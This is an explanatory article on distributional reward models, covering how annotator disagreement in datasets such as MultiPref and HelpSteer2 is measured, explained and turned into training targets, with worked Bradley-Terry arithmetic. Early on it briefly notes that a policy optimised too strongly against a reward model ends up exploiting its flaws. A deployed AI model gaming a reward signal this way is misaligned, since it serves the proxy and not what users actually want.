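# Predicting distributions of human preferences over AI responses with reward models

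## Reward models and disagreement between annotators

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how people would judge a text written by a language model. Most reward models return one number for each text, but a distributional reward model estimates how judgements would vary across a population. For example, it might predict that 70% of people would call an answer helpful, 20% unhelpful and 10% harmful. Developers use reward models mainly to train chat assistants. The spread of judgements matters in training because people often disagree about the same answer.

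### From human judgements to a trained model

A prompt is the text a user submits to a language model, which may include earlier turns of the conversation, and a response is the text the model returns. An annotator is a person who judges responses for a developer, usually for pay, though some developers use a language model instead. Annotators usually read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, but in some projects they grade each response. The prompts, responses and judgements together form a preference dataset.

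A developer trains the reward model on this dataset to score the responses that annotators preferred higher than the ones they rejected. Annotators can read only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the reward model scores the rest.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the procedure in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions. They collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them. Then the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to many prompts, and an optimisation algorithm makes the responses that the reward model scores highly more probable. A penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point, because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimised too strongly for it ends up exploiting its flaws. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From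 Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that under strong optimisation even a small gap between two scores can move a large amount of probability. A seemingly minor error in the reward model can therefore grow in the policy.

This training mostly changes style. Lambert credits it with the warmth, tone and formatting that users now expect of an assistant, and treats it as one part of a longer process. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the policy for correct ones, but much of what people ask can't be checked this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot are matters of human preference. People probably differ in how they judge these qualities.

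### How several judgements become one label

Careful developers ask several annotators about the same response and then reduce their answers to one. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems take the majority vote and discard the rest as noise around a single true answer. Other systems average the answers.

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people grade each response and added two more when the first three were far apart. They kept the three gradings that agreed best, and dropped the sample if the helpfulness grades still differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, which removed about 10% of samples. All stages of filtering together removed about half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected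 by chance. They filtered the data because noisy grades can confuse a reward model about what earns a high score, but they acknowledged that some of the differences came from subjectivity or individual preference.

The successor dataset uses the same method but collects comparisons instead of grades. Wang and colleagues removed pairs with large remaining disagreement, partly because they considered the task "overly subjective". They averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result to a whole number. If one annotator slightly prefers the first response and another slightly prefers the second, their votes can cancel to a tie, and the reward model was not trained on ties. The published kappa of 0.890 measures agreement after this filtering, so it is a poor guide to how much the original annotators agreed.

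Averages and majority votes can hide disagreement between annotators. Suppose eight people grade two responses from 1 to 5. All eight give the first response a 4. Six give the second a 5, and the other two give it a 1 because they find it harmful. Both responses average 4, and a majority approves of both. A reward model that perfectly learned either the average or the majority label would score the two responses the same, so a developer could not use its scores to steer the policy away from the second.

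### How often annotators disagree

The loss would matter little if such cases were rare. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts them using the individual judgements behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. The version of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 used in the paper restores high-disagreement samples that had been removed, and has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The prompts in both datasets come mainly from real users.

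Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging when annotators disagree about which response is better, excluding pairs on which every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Under a stricter test, which requires some annotators to significantly prefer one response and others to significantly prefer the other, the figures are 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 therefore has less disagreement overall but more strong disagreement. Before any filtering, kappa for preferences was 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2.

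Disagreement rates depend a good deal on whose judgments are compared. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that trained experts and hired members of the public, judging the same 209 comparisons, reached the same verdict on 70% and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner. Four individuals have many more chances to disagree than two groups do, and a disagreement between any of them can make a MultiPref pair diverge. But the annotators that Zhang and colleagues studied were a fairly narrow group. All were fluent in English, and HelpSteer2 took only annotators based in the United States, so a worldwide public might well disagree more often.

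### Why they disagree

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. Three authors then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to well over 100%.

| Class | Cause | What annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
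|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Task underspecification | Which of two valid readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail and how many examples to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Quality of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
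| Refusals | Safety | Caution on a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | A claim that the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | One response helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | Two ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | Whether a fault is there and how much it counts | 14% | 24% |

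Some of the cases are very ordinary. One prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. In another, the model is told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). It introduces itself as a server in one response and prints a command prompt in the other, and neither is wrong. The zeros in the HelpSteer2 column probably reflect its prompts more than its annotators, since MultiPref includes prompts from a collection built to test harmlessness.

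The coders agreed moderately well. When only identical sets of causes counted as a match, kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. With so few pairs coded, each percentage in the table could easily be off by several points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements are influenced by taste or by an underspecified prompt, and that most reflect individual preference rather than annotator error. Their ranking of causes supports this, since verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets and this kind of training shapes style more than anything else. But a disagreement "influenced by" taste can have other causes too. A pair on which length mattered may also contain a factual mistake that only one annotator caught. In HelpSteer2, nearly a quarter of diverging pairs involve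 errors in the responses, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness grades in that dataset. When 30% of annotators mark down a response that contains an error, they may be the only ones who noticed it.

The list also omits careless annotation. If two annotators rush through a comparison of a long and a short response and choose differently, a later reader could reasonably attribute their disagreement to verbosity. Ruling out carelessness requires having the same annotator judge the same pair more than once.

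### Three sources of spread

Preference data varies partly because people disagree with each other and partly because the same person may judge a response differently on another day. A reward model's predictions may also be uncertain because it was trained on too little data to predict people's judgments reliably. Papers often conflate these three sources, though each requires a different remedy.

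People often reverse their own preferences when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to their own past queries, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later with their old answers hidden. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better. Ten people is a very small sample, but the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences between the responses, so near-identical texts are unlikely to explain the reversals.

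Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, also checked whether annotators rate near-identical items consistently, using two existing datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Across PRISM, 20% of the near-duplicate items that one person had rated twice received scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, but this overstates the inconsistency because four of the seven prompt pairs differ in meaning, so even a perfectly consistent annotator should score them differently. On the three pairs that differ only in wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

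Ghafouri and colleagues give evidence that inconsistencies in individual annotators' ratings do not cancel out over many annotators. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering makes for a better reward model.

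They also describe a case that repeated judgements cannot detect, in which annotators interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each will answer consistently, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Clearer instructions might remove this disagreement, but they would not remove one caused by some annotators' dislike of long answers.

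A reward model's own uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, is distinct from disagreement between annotators and shrinks as the model is trained on more data. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, describes the usual way to measure it, which is to train an ensemble and see how far apart its members' scores for a response are. The members can be separate reward models with different random starting points, or small scoring heads on top of one language model. Their scores may differ widely on a prompt unlike anything in the training data, even if every human reader would give the same verdict. With enough human judgements to learn from, the members may also make nearly the same prediction that the public is evenly split on a response. The spread in judgements that remains however much data is collected is called aleatoric uncertainty, and reward models that predict a mean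 and a variance for each response are meant to capture it.

The term "aleatoric" is too broad for the present purpose because it covers both real division among the public and mislabelled data. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to inconsistent labelling, and tests for it by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the training data. Random swaps imitate labelling mistakes, but not a minority's consistent preferences, such as a dislike of bullet points. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) distinguishes disagreement between annotators, which indicates uncertainty in the thing judged, from an annotator's unreliability or lack of confidence, which indicates measurement error.

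In the following sections, distributional reward models are meant to predict differences between people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write that a claim to match the distribution of opinion in a population means little unless the population is specified, and that a widely spread prediction may reflect either real disagreement or only the model's uncertainty. Ensembles help with the model's uncertainty. Inconsistency in each person's judgements is harder to separate from disagreement, because most preference datasets ask each person about each response only once. If 30% of annotators call a response harmful, 30% of the population may consistently hold that view, or every person may have a 30% chance of giving that answer, and a single round of judgements can't distinguish these cases.

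## Turning many judgements into a target distribution

For each response in the training data, the developer of a distributional reward model supplies a target distribution, which is the share of each answer that the model should predict. The obvious way to get these shares is to ask several people and count their answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this method step by step in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, although the judgements they used came from a language model.

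### Counting judgements in six categories

In their scheme, an annotator rates a response as helpful, neutral or unhelpful, and as harmless or harmful. This gives six categories, each with a fixed reward. The table shows the rewards and an invented example in which ten people judge a response. Eight call it helpful and harmless, and two call it unhelpful and harmful. An eleventh person then calls it neutral and harmless.

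| Category | Reward | Share among ten people | Share among eleven people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 | 0.8 | 0.727 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Unhelpful, harmless | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unhelpful, harmful | −3 | 0.2 | 0.182 |

Li and colleagues write each judgement as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place of the chosen category and zeros elsewhere. Eight of the first ten people contribute (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and two contribute (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The target distribution is the average of the ten lists, (0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2).

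The mean reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2, although each person's judgement is either 1 or −3. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (−3 − 0.2)² = 2.56. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.6.

The shares come from the annotators, while the rewards express how much worse harm is than unhelpfulness. If the worst category had a reward of −5 instead of −3, the mean would fall to −0.2 and the shares would stay the same. A useless but harmless response and a helpful but harmful one both have a reward of −1, so only the shares distinguish them.

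The two questions also overlap, because Li and colleagues count incorrect information as a reason to call a response unhelpful and as a reason to call it harmful. The two critics in the example may therefore have seen a danger or just a factual mistake.

### Adding votes and smoothing unanimous ones

When the eleventh person answers, there is no need to recount the first ten. If n people have already judged the response, then

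new distribution = (n × old distribution + new vote) / (n + 1).

The share for "helpful, harmless" becomes (10 × 0.8 + 0) / 11, or 0.727. The mean reward rises slightly to 0.227 and the variance falls to 2.33.

Li and colleagues call this step a Bayesian update, and elsewhere a beta distribution update, but the arithmetic is a running average. A beta distribution describes uncertainty about a single share, so it suits a yes-or-no question. The equivalent for six categories is a Dirichlet distribution. If the old shares count as n votes, the Dirichlet's mean after one more vote is exactly the running average. A full Bayesian treatment would also track how uncertain the shares are, which the running average alone doesn't show. For example, a share of 0.8 from ten people is much less certain than 0.8 from a thousand.

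Li and colleagues also present the update as a way to follow preferences that change over time, but it would follow them slowly because old votes count as much as new ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people approve of a response, and then the next 100 people all object. The estimated approval would still be 73%. To track the change, a developer would have to give recent votes more weight.

To keep the reward model from becoming overconfident on responses that everyone judges the same way, Li and colleagues alter the target slightly, which is called label smoothing. The usual method takes a little probability from the chosen category and spreads it evenly over all the categories. Spreading 6% this way turns a unanimous "helpful, harmless" into (0.95, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), which implies that 3% of people find the response harmful, although no annotator did. To avoid this, Li and colleagues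 move probability only to the next most likely category, as in (0.999, 0.001, 0, 0, 0, 0).

They offer a proof that targeted smoothing distorts the target less than even smoothing. They measure distortion by optimal transport distance. Each move of probability between categories counts as the amount moved times the difference between the two rewards, and the distance is the smallest total that makes one distribution match the other. Moving 5% from "helpful, harmless" to "neutral, harmless" gives a distance of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Even smoothing in the example above gives 0.01 × (0.5 + 2 + 2 + 2.5 + 4) = 0.11.

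But the proof assumes that moving probability to the next most likely category carries the smallest penalty, which isn't always true. Some responses please nearly everyone and alarm a few, so the next most likely category is "unhelpful, harmful". Moving 5% there carries a penalty of 0.20, nearly twice that of even smoothing. And when the vote is unanimous, the other five categories are tied at zero, so the votes don't determine which comes next. At the 0.1% in Li and colleagues' example, though, either choice barely changes the target.

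### Simulated annotators

Li and colleagues took 8,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset and 4,000 from its harmlessness part. In each pair, one response is marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They built a separate target for each response, which gave 24,000 targets. They got the judgements from a commercial language model instead of a real crowd, because a large and varied group of annotators would have been too expensive. Even seven human judgements per response would have meant 168,000 annotations, about four times as many as MultiPref contains.

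The language model first estimated the whole distribution at once, using a prompt with instructions to represent "a wide range of people's thoughts" and divide 100% among the six categories. For a rejected response, the prompt also included the distribution already estimated for the chosen one, a statement that people saw the rejected response as less helpful (or less harmless), and an instruction to expect it to be worse. The original human label therefore increases the difference between the two targets, but the spread within each target is the language model's guess.

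The language model then judged each response again in seven roles: a strict scientist, an amiable kindergarten teacher, an aggressive politician, an impulsive teenager, a responsible CEO, an eccentric artist and a "helpful assistant". Each role picked one category, and Li and colleagues added the seven votes to the first estimate with the running average. They don't say how many votes the first estimate counted as, so the roles' share of the target is unclear. It would be 87.5% if the first estimate counted as one vote, but only 7% if it counted as 93.

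The prompt and the reward table also list the categories in different orders. The third category is "neutral, harmless" in the prompt but "unhelpful, harmless" in the table, so a developer who reuses the prompts without reordering the rewards will give "neutral, harmless" a reward of −1 instead of 0.5.

Personas can change a language model's verdict. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks about the equipment and rules for horseshoes. When the model played a machine-learning engineer, it preferred the response that annotators had rejected, because that response was more concise. When it played a strict scientist, it preferred the chosen response for its precise measurements. But this doesn't show that real engineers and scientists would disagree in the same way. Even if every role were realistic, the mix of roles wouldn't match any real population, because CEOs and artists each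 make up one seventh of it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated distributions are biased and suggest collecting human judgements instead.

There is little direct evidence on how well simulated annotators match the spread of human judgements. Wang and colleagues hired specialists for HelpSteer3-Preference, the successor to HelpSteer2, partly because they knew of no evidence on how well a language model could imitate a specialist when giving preference feedback.

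The closest measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave a language model a widely used judging prompt and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on the better response, 73.8% of pairs with diverging preferences, and 42.6% of pairs that most annotators called a tie. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%. The judge could therefore recognise some ties, but on MultiPref it named a winner about as often when annotators' preferences diverged as when they agreed on the better response.

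The judge's choices were also consistently skewed. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a risky request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

Zhang and colleagues tested one judge with no persona, so a panel of personas might do better. The panel would have to overcome the leanings of the single model that plays every persona, and adding personas wouldn't remove an error they all share. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating synthetic personas as a measured population, and note that a model can respond to a demographic label with stereotypes. A developer could check the panel fairly easily by collecting human judgements for a sample of responses, then comparing the shares of people and personas that gave each judgement. Li and colleagues had no human judgements for such a comparison.

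### Ratings, graded comparisons and vote shares

Few datasets ask annotators to choose among six categories. Most offer one of the other formats below.

| Format | Example | Annotators per item | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category for each response | Li and colleagues | Seven simulated | Kind of approval or objection | Degrees within a category |
| 1–5 rating of each response | HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | Level and spread for each response | Reasons for a low rating |
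| Graded comparison of two responses | MultiPref | 4 | Direction and strength of preference | Whether either response is good |
| Vote share | Computed from other formats | Varies | Direction of preference | Strength, and often ties |

Ratings keep the most information about a single response, as long as each rating stays linked to the person who gave it. Suppose two annotators rate responses A and B, and each response gets one 5 and one 1. One annotator may have given both responses a 5 and the other given both a 1, in which case neither has a preference. Or each may have given a 5 to a different response, in which case they disagree completely. The separate distributions for A and B are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowing who gave each rating.

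The link also helps when people use the scale differently. Someone who rarely gives a 5 will rate both responses lower, which doesn't affect the difference between the ratings. In HelpSteer2, the same annotators rated both responses to a prompt one after the other, which Wang and colleagues found gave better calibrated scores. Zhang and colleagues could therefore turn the ratings into comparisons, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

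A graded comparison can't show whether an annotator thought both responses were excellent or both were terrible. HelpSteer3 partly fixes this by letting annotators answer that neither response is valid, but Wang and colleagues removed every sample that received that answer. The other options run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

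The grades may also depend on who trained the annotators. In the general, science and programming parts of HelpSteer3, the final labels cluster around −2 and 2, while in the multilingual part they cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the company Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three parts and a different company, Translated, supplied them for the multilingual part. Easier multilingual prompts could also explain it. If the companies are the cause, a model trained on the grades would learn a difference in annotator training as though it were a difference in opinion.

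The simplest target is the vote share. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) record each annotator's choice as 1 or 0 and average the choices to get a soft label. If three of four annotators prefer response A, the soft label is 0.75, whereas a majority label would be 1. They use these labels with the MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM datasets.

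A vote share discards how much better or worse each person finds a response. If people prefer whichever response they put in the category with the higher reward, the response that eight of ten people called helpful and harmless gets a vote share of 0.8 against a bland one that all ten called neutral and harmless. Yet its mean reward is 0.2, while the bland one's is 0.5. Its vote share would still be 0.8 if the two critics had merely found it useless.

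Ties are another difficulty because a label of 1 or 0 cannot represent them. *ResponseRank* (2025), which concerns learning how strongly people prefer a response, reports that 26% of the individual annotations in a length-filtered version of MultiPref are ties. When two annotators prefer response A and two call a tie, A's vote share is 1 if the developer drops the ties and 0.75 if each tie counts as half a vote for A.

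A developer also needs the unfiltered judgements. Suppose five people compare two responses on the HelpSteer3 scale and answer −3, 1, 2, 2 and 2. Four of the five prefer the second response, so its vote share is 0.8. Wang and colleagues' procedure keeps the three answers that agree most closely, here the three 2s, which raises the share to 1.

*PersonalLLM* (2024) simulates its voters using ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a different set of weights on the ten models, and the user's score for a response is the weighted average of the models' scores. *PersonalLLM* expects the models to agree on which responses are good and which are bad, but to differ when comparing several good ones. This makes it easy to create thousands of users, but if all ten models prefer response A, every user will too. The method for choosing weights also affects how often the users disagree, so a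 vote share in this dataset doesn't estimate how any human population would vote.

### The annotators and the population

Real annotators aren't a random sample of the public either. According to Zhang and colleagues, 189 people recruited through the platform Prolific annotated MultiPref (*ResponseRank* gives 227), so each judged roughly 200 pairs. Two of the four judgements on each pair come from people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. About 1,000 people in the United States annotated HelpSteer2. HelpSteer3's annotators are more international than the others, with more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, but they needed a relevant degree for the science prompts and work experience in software engineering for the programming ones. On those prompts, they are much more expert than the average user.

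Selection continues after recruitment. In HelpSteer2, the company that managed the annotators removed the work of those who consistently disagreed with the others. This excludes careless annotators, but probably also careful ones with unusual tastes. HelpSteer3 filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so the dataset contains little evidence about what share of people would find a response dangerous. It also told annotators to check whether code had enough comments and followed established styles. The resulting shares partly reflect how trained annotators apply instructions, and users who never see those instructions may judge differently.

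If the annotators fall into known groups, a developer can reweight the groups. Wu and Bodhwani write the population's distribution as the average of the groups' distributions, weighted by each group's share of the population. Suppose 40% of people with a graduate degree and 10% of everyone else would call a response harmful. A pool in which half the annotators have a graduate degree, like MultiPref's, would give an estimate of 25%. In a population where one person in ten has such a degree, the true figure would be 13%.

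Reweighting works only if every person belongs to exactly one group and the annotators in each group resemble the group's other members. For example, graduates who do paid annotation through Prolific may not judge responses the way other graduates do. Dividing people more finely, say by age and religion as well, makes the people in each group more alike but leaves fewer annotators per group.

### How far an observed share can be off

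Even a perfectly representative pool gives only a rough estimate when a handful of people judge each response. If a share p of the population would give some answer, the share of n randomly chosen annotators who give it has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an evenly divided population and four annotators, this is √(0.25/4) = 0.25.

An error that large can make a divided public look united. With four annotators, vote shares can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the public is evenly divided and no one rates the responses as tied, the four annotators split two against two only 37.5% of the time and are unanimous 12.5% of the time. A sample of four can also easily miss a small minority.

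| Annotators | Standard deviation when the true share is 0.5 | Chance that an evenly divided public looks unanimous | Chance of missing a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 25% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.05 | Practically 0% | Less than 0.01% |

Smoothing changes a unanimous target by only 0.1%. This looks very small, given that seven independent human judges would all agree 48% of the time even if 10% of the public disagreed with them.

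Small samples also understate the spread. The variance among n people is, on average, (n − 1)/n of the variance in the population, so four annotators understate it by a quarter on average. If the ten people in the running example are a random sample, the best estimate of the population variance is 2.56 × 10/9, or about 2.84. HelpSteer2 is harder to correct because it collected two more judgements only where the first three were far apart. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so roughly a fifth of them had five.

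Training can tolerate a good deal of this error because, whatever the true share is, the errors average out to zero over many random samples. A reward model trained on thousands of similar responses can therefore learn shares more accurate than any single label in its training data. Checking its prediction for one response is much harder, because the observed share may be off by 0.25. More responses don't correct for an unrepresentative pool, though. The same 200 or so people judged all of MultiPref, so their shared tastes affect every pair.

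## What a single-score reward model says about a distribution

Most developers train a reward model that gives each response one number, instead of building a target distribution. They usually train it by regression on ratings, which loses the spread of judgements entirely, or by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons, which keeps part of it.

### Regression on ratings

In regression, the reward model learns to predict ratings, such as the 1–5 helpfulness grades in HelpSteer2. Training makes the squared error, (score − rating)², as small as possible on average. When several people rate the same response, this average has two parts:

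average squared error = (score − mean rating)² + variance of the ratings.

The score affects only the first part, which is zero when the score equals the mean. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the corresponding result for utility, a number measuring how good one person finds a response. If the reward model can assign any score to any response, regression gives each response its average utility.

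Suppose ten people all rate one response 3, while another response gets five 1s and five 5s. A score of 3 minimizes the mean squared error for both. That error is 0 for the first response and 4 for the second, so a developer could find the disagreement by inspecting the training errors. But a new response has no ratings, so if the reward model gives it a 3, the developer can't tell from the score whether people would agree about it.

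### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of two responses into a probability that a person prefers one to the other. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so a score of 2.3 has no meaning by itself.

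For each comparison, the training loss is −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response). If the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.30. When a share p of annotators prefer A, the average loss is

−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P),

which is smallest when P = p. The best gap is therefore ln(p / (1 − p)). A vote share of 60% gives ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

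| Share who prefer A | Best score gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A Bradley-Terry model predicts a distribution, but only over which of two responses people prefer. If it scores response A 0.41 higher than response B, a developer can work out that about 40% of people would prefer B, but not whether those people find A dangerous or just slightly dull.

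*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a true score. Each annotator adds a personal deviation to both scores and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two deviations follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The 40% who prefer B are the annotators whose deviations favor B by more than A's lead of 0.41. If the difference follows a standard normal distribution instead, the formula becomes the Thurstone model, and a 60% vote share corresponds to a gap of 0.25.

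In both models, the curve has the same width for every pair and only its centre moves, so predicted opinions about a poem vary as much as predicted opinions about a sum. If a pair splits the public evenly, the model can represent this only by giving the two responses equal scores.

Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the randomness comes from each choice rather than from differences between annotators, so we can't use the gap to separate disagreement between people from each person's inconsistency.

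### One vote share, two populations

Two populations can have the same vote share even if they have no judgements in common. In this invented example, people place each response in one of Li and colleagues' six categories and prefer the response whose category has the higher reward.

| Share of people | Population 1 on A | Population 1 on B | Population 2 on A | Population 2 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
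| 60% | Helpful, harmless | Neutral, harmless | Neutral, harmful | Unhelpful, harmful |
| 40% | Neutral, harmless | Helpful, harmless | Unhelpful, harmful | Neutral, harmful |

In both populations, 60% prefer A, so the best gap is 0.41. But everybody in population 2 calls A harmful, while nobody in population 1 does. Regression on the category rewards would distinguish the populations, since A's mean reward is 0.8 in the first and −2.1 in the second. It would still not show the 60–40 split within each.

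Comparisons between responses A and B may not show which has the higher average utility, even if we know how much people value B. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which everyone values B at 0. In one population, half the people value A at 3 and half at −1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Half of each population prefers A to B, but A's average utility is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. They conclude that no method can always rank responses by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

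### Hard and soft labels

A hard label records only the winner of a comparison, and one taken from a majority vote makes the fitted gap too large.

Suppose again that 60% of the public prefer A. A randomly chosen annotator picks A 60% of the time, but the majority of a panel picks A more often. A Bradley-Terry model fits the frequency of the labels in its training data, so it gives A a higher probability when trained on majority votes than when trained on individual annotators' choices.

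| Annotators per pair | Chance that the majority picks A | Best gap for majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 101 | 98% | About 3.8 |

The more annotators a developer uses, the more a majority label exaggerates the public's preference. With an unlimited panel, the label would always be A, the response most people prefer, and the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two scores grew. In practice, the gap stays finite because developers stop training early or penalise extreme scores, and because the model must also fit similar pairs with other labels.

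A soft label avoids the exaggeration by replacing p in the average loss above with the vote share, so the best gap for a label of 0.6 is 0.41. Training on every vote as a separate hard label gives the same average loss. When Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref this way instead of with majority labels, the average predicted probability for the chosen response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed.

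*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the observed shares are the right target wherever annotators systematically disagree, because they estimate the population's shares better than any single vote does. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with hard labels drawn from the annotators' votes, using images that many people had labelled. The two did equally well when the full set of votes was available, but hard labels did better when each image had only a few votes. Even without a replication on preferences, this result makes hard labels appealing in practice, since most preference datasets have at most five votes per pair.

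Soft labels represent disagreement as a smaller gap between two responses' scores, but a gap can also be small because the responses are nearly the same. For MultiPref, Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each response, so the label is 0.5 both when all four annotators call a tie and when two clearly prefer A and two clearly prefer B. The best gap is zero in both cases, so training a policy on these scores doesn't push it towards either response. This is fine when the responses are interchangeable, but when users are split this way, either choice leaves half of them with a response they clearly like less.

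Adding a separate probability for ties does not fix this. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) adapts a 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry in which A wins only if its lead exceeds a threshold α. The paper mainly uses this to train policies directly on comparisons, but it also works for reward models. When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance of a tie is (φ − 1) / (φ + 1), where φ = exp(α). Since α is the same for every pair, all pairs with equal scores get the same chance of a tie. With φ = 2, the model predicts that a third of people will call a tie, whether the two responses are nearly identical or split the public into opposing camps.

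### Graded feedback

Annotators often say how strongly they prefer a response, and developers often discard this information. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta's Llama team collected four strengths of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded comparisons graded at the other two. Liu and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same". They use this number as a soft label, which a single annotator can therefore supply.

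The method relies on one condition, marginal unbiasedness. The average label annotators give a pair must equal the share of the population that prefers A. If that share is 0.8 and annotators can answer 0, 0.5 or 1, the condition holds when 60% answer 1 and 40% answer 0.5. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

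People normally use "slightly better" for the strength of their own preference, so the average label can differ from the share of people who prefer a response. If everyone slightly prefers A, the share is 100% but the labels average 0.75. If 60% of people strongly prefer A and 40% slightly prefer B, the labels average 0.7 instead of 0.6. Liu and colleagues address this by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Annotators would then be forecasting other people's opinions, and a group with similar tastes could easily misjudge the public in the same direction.

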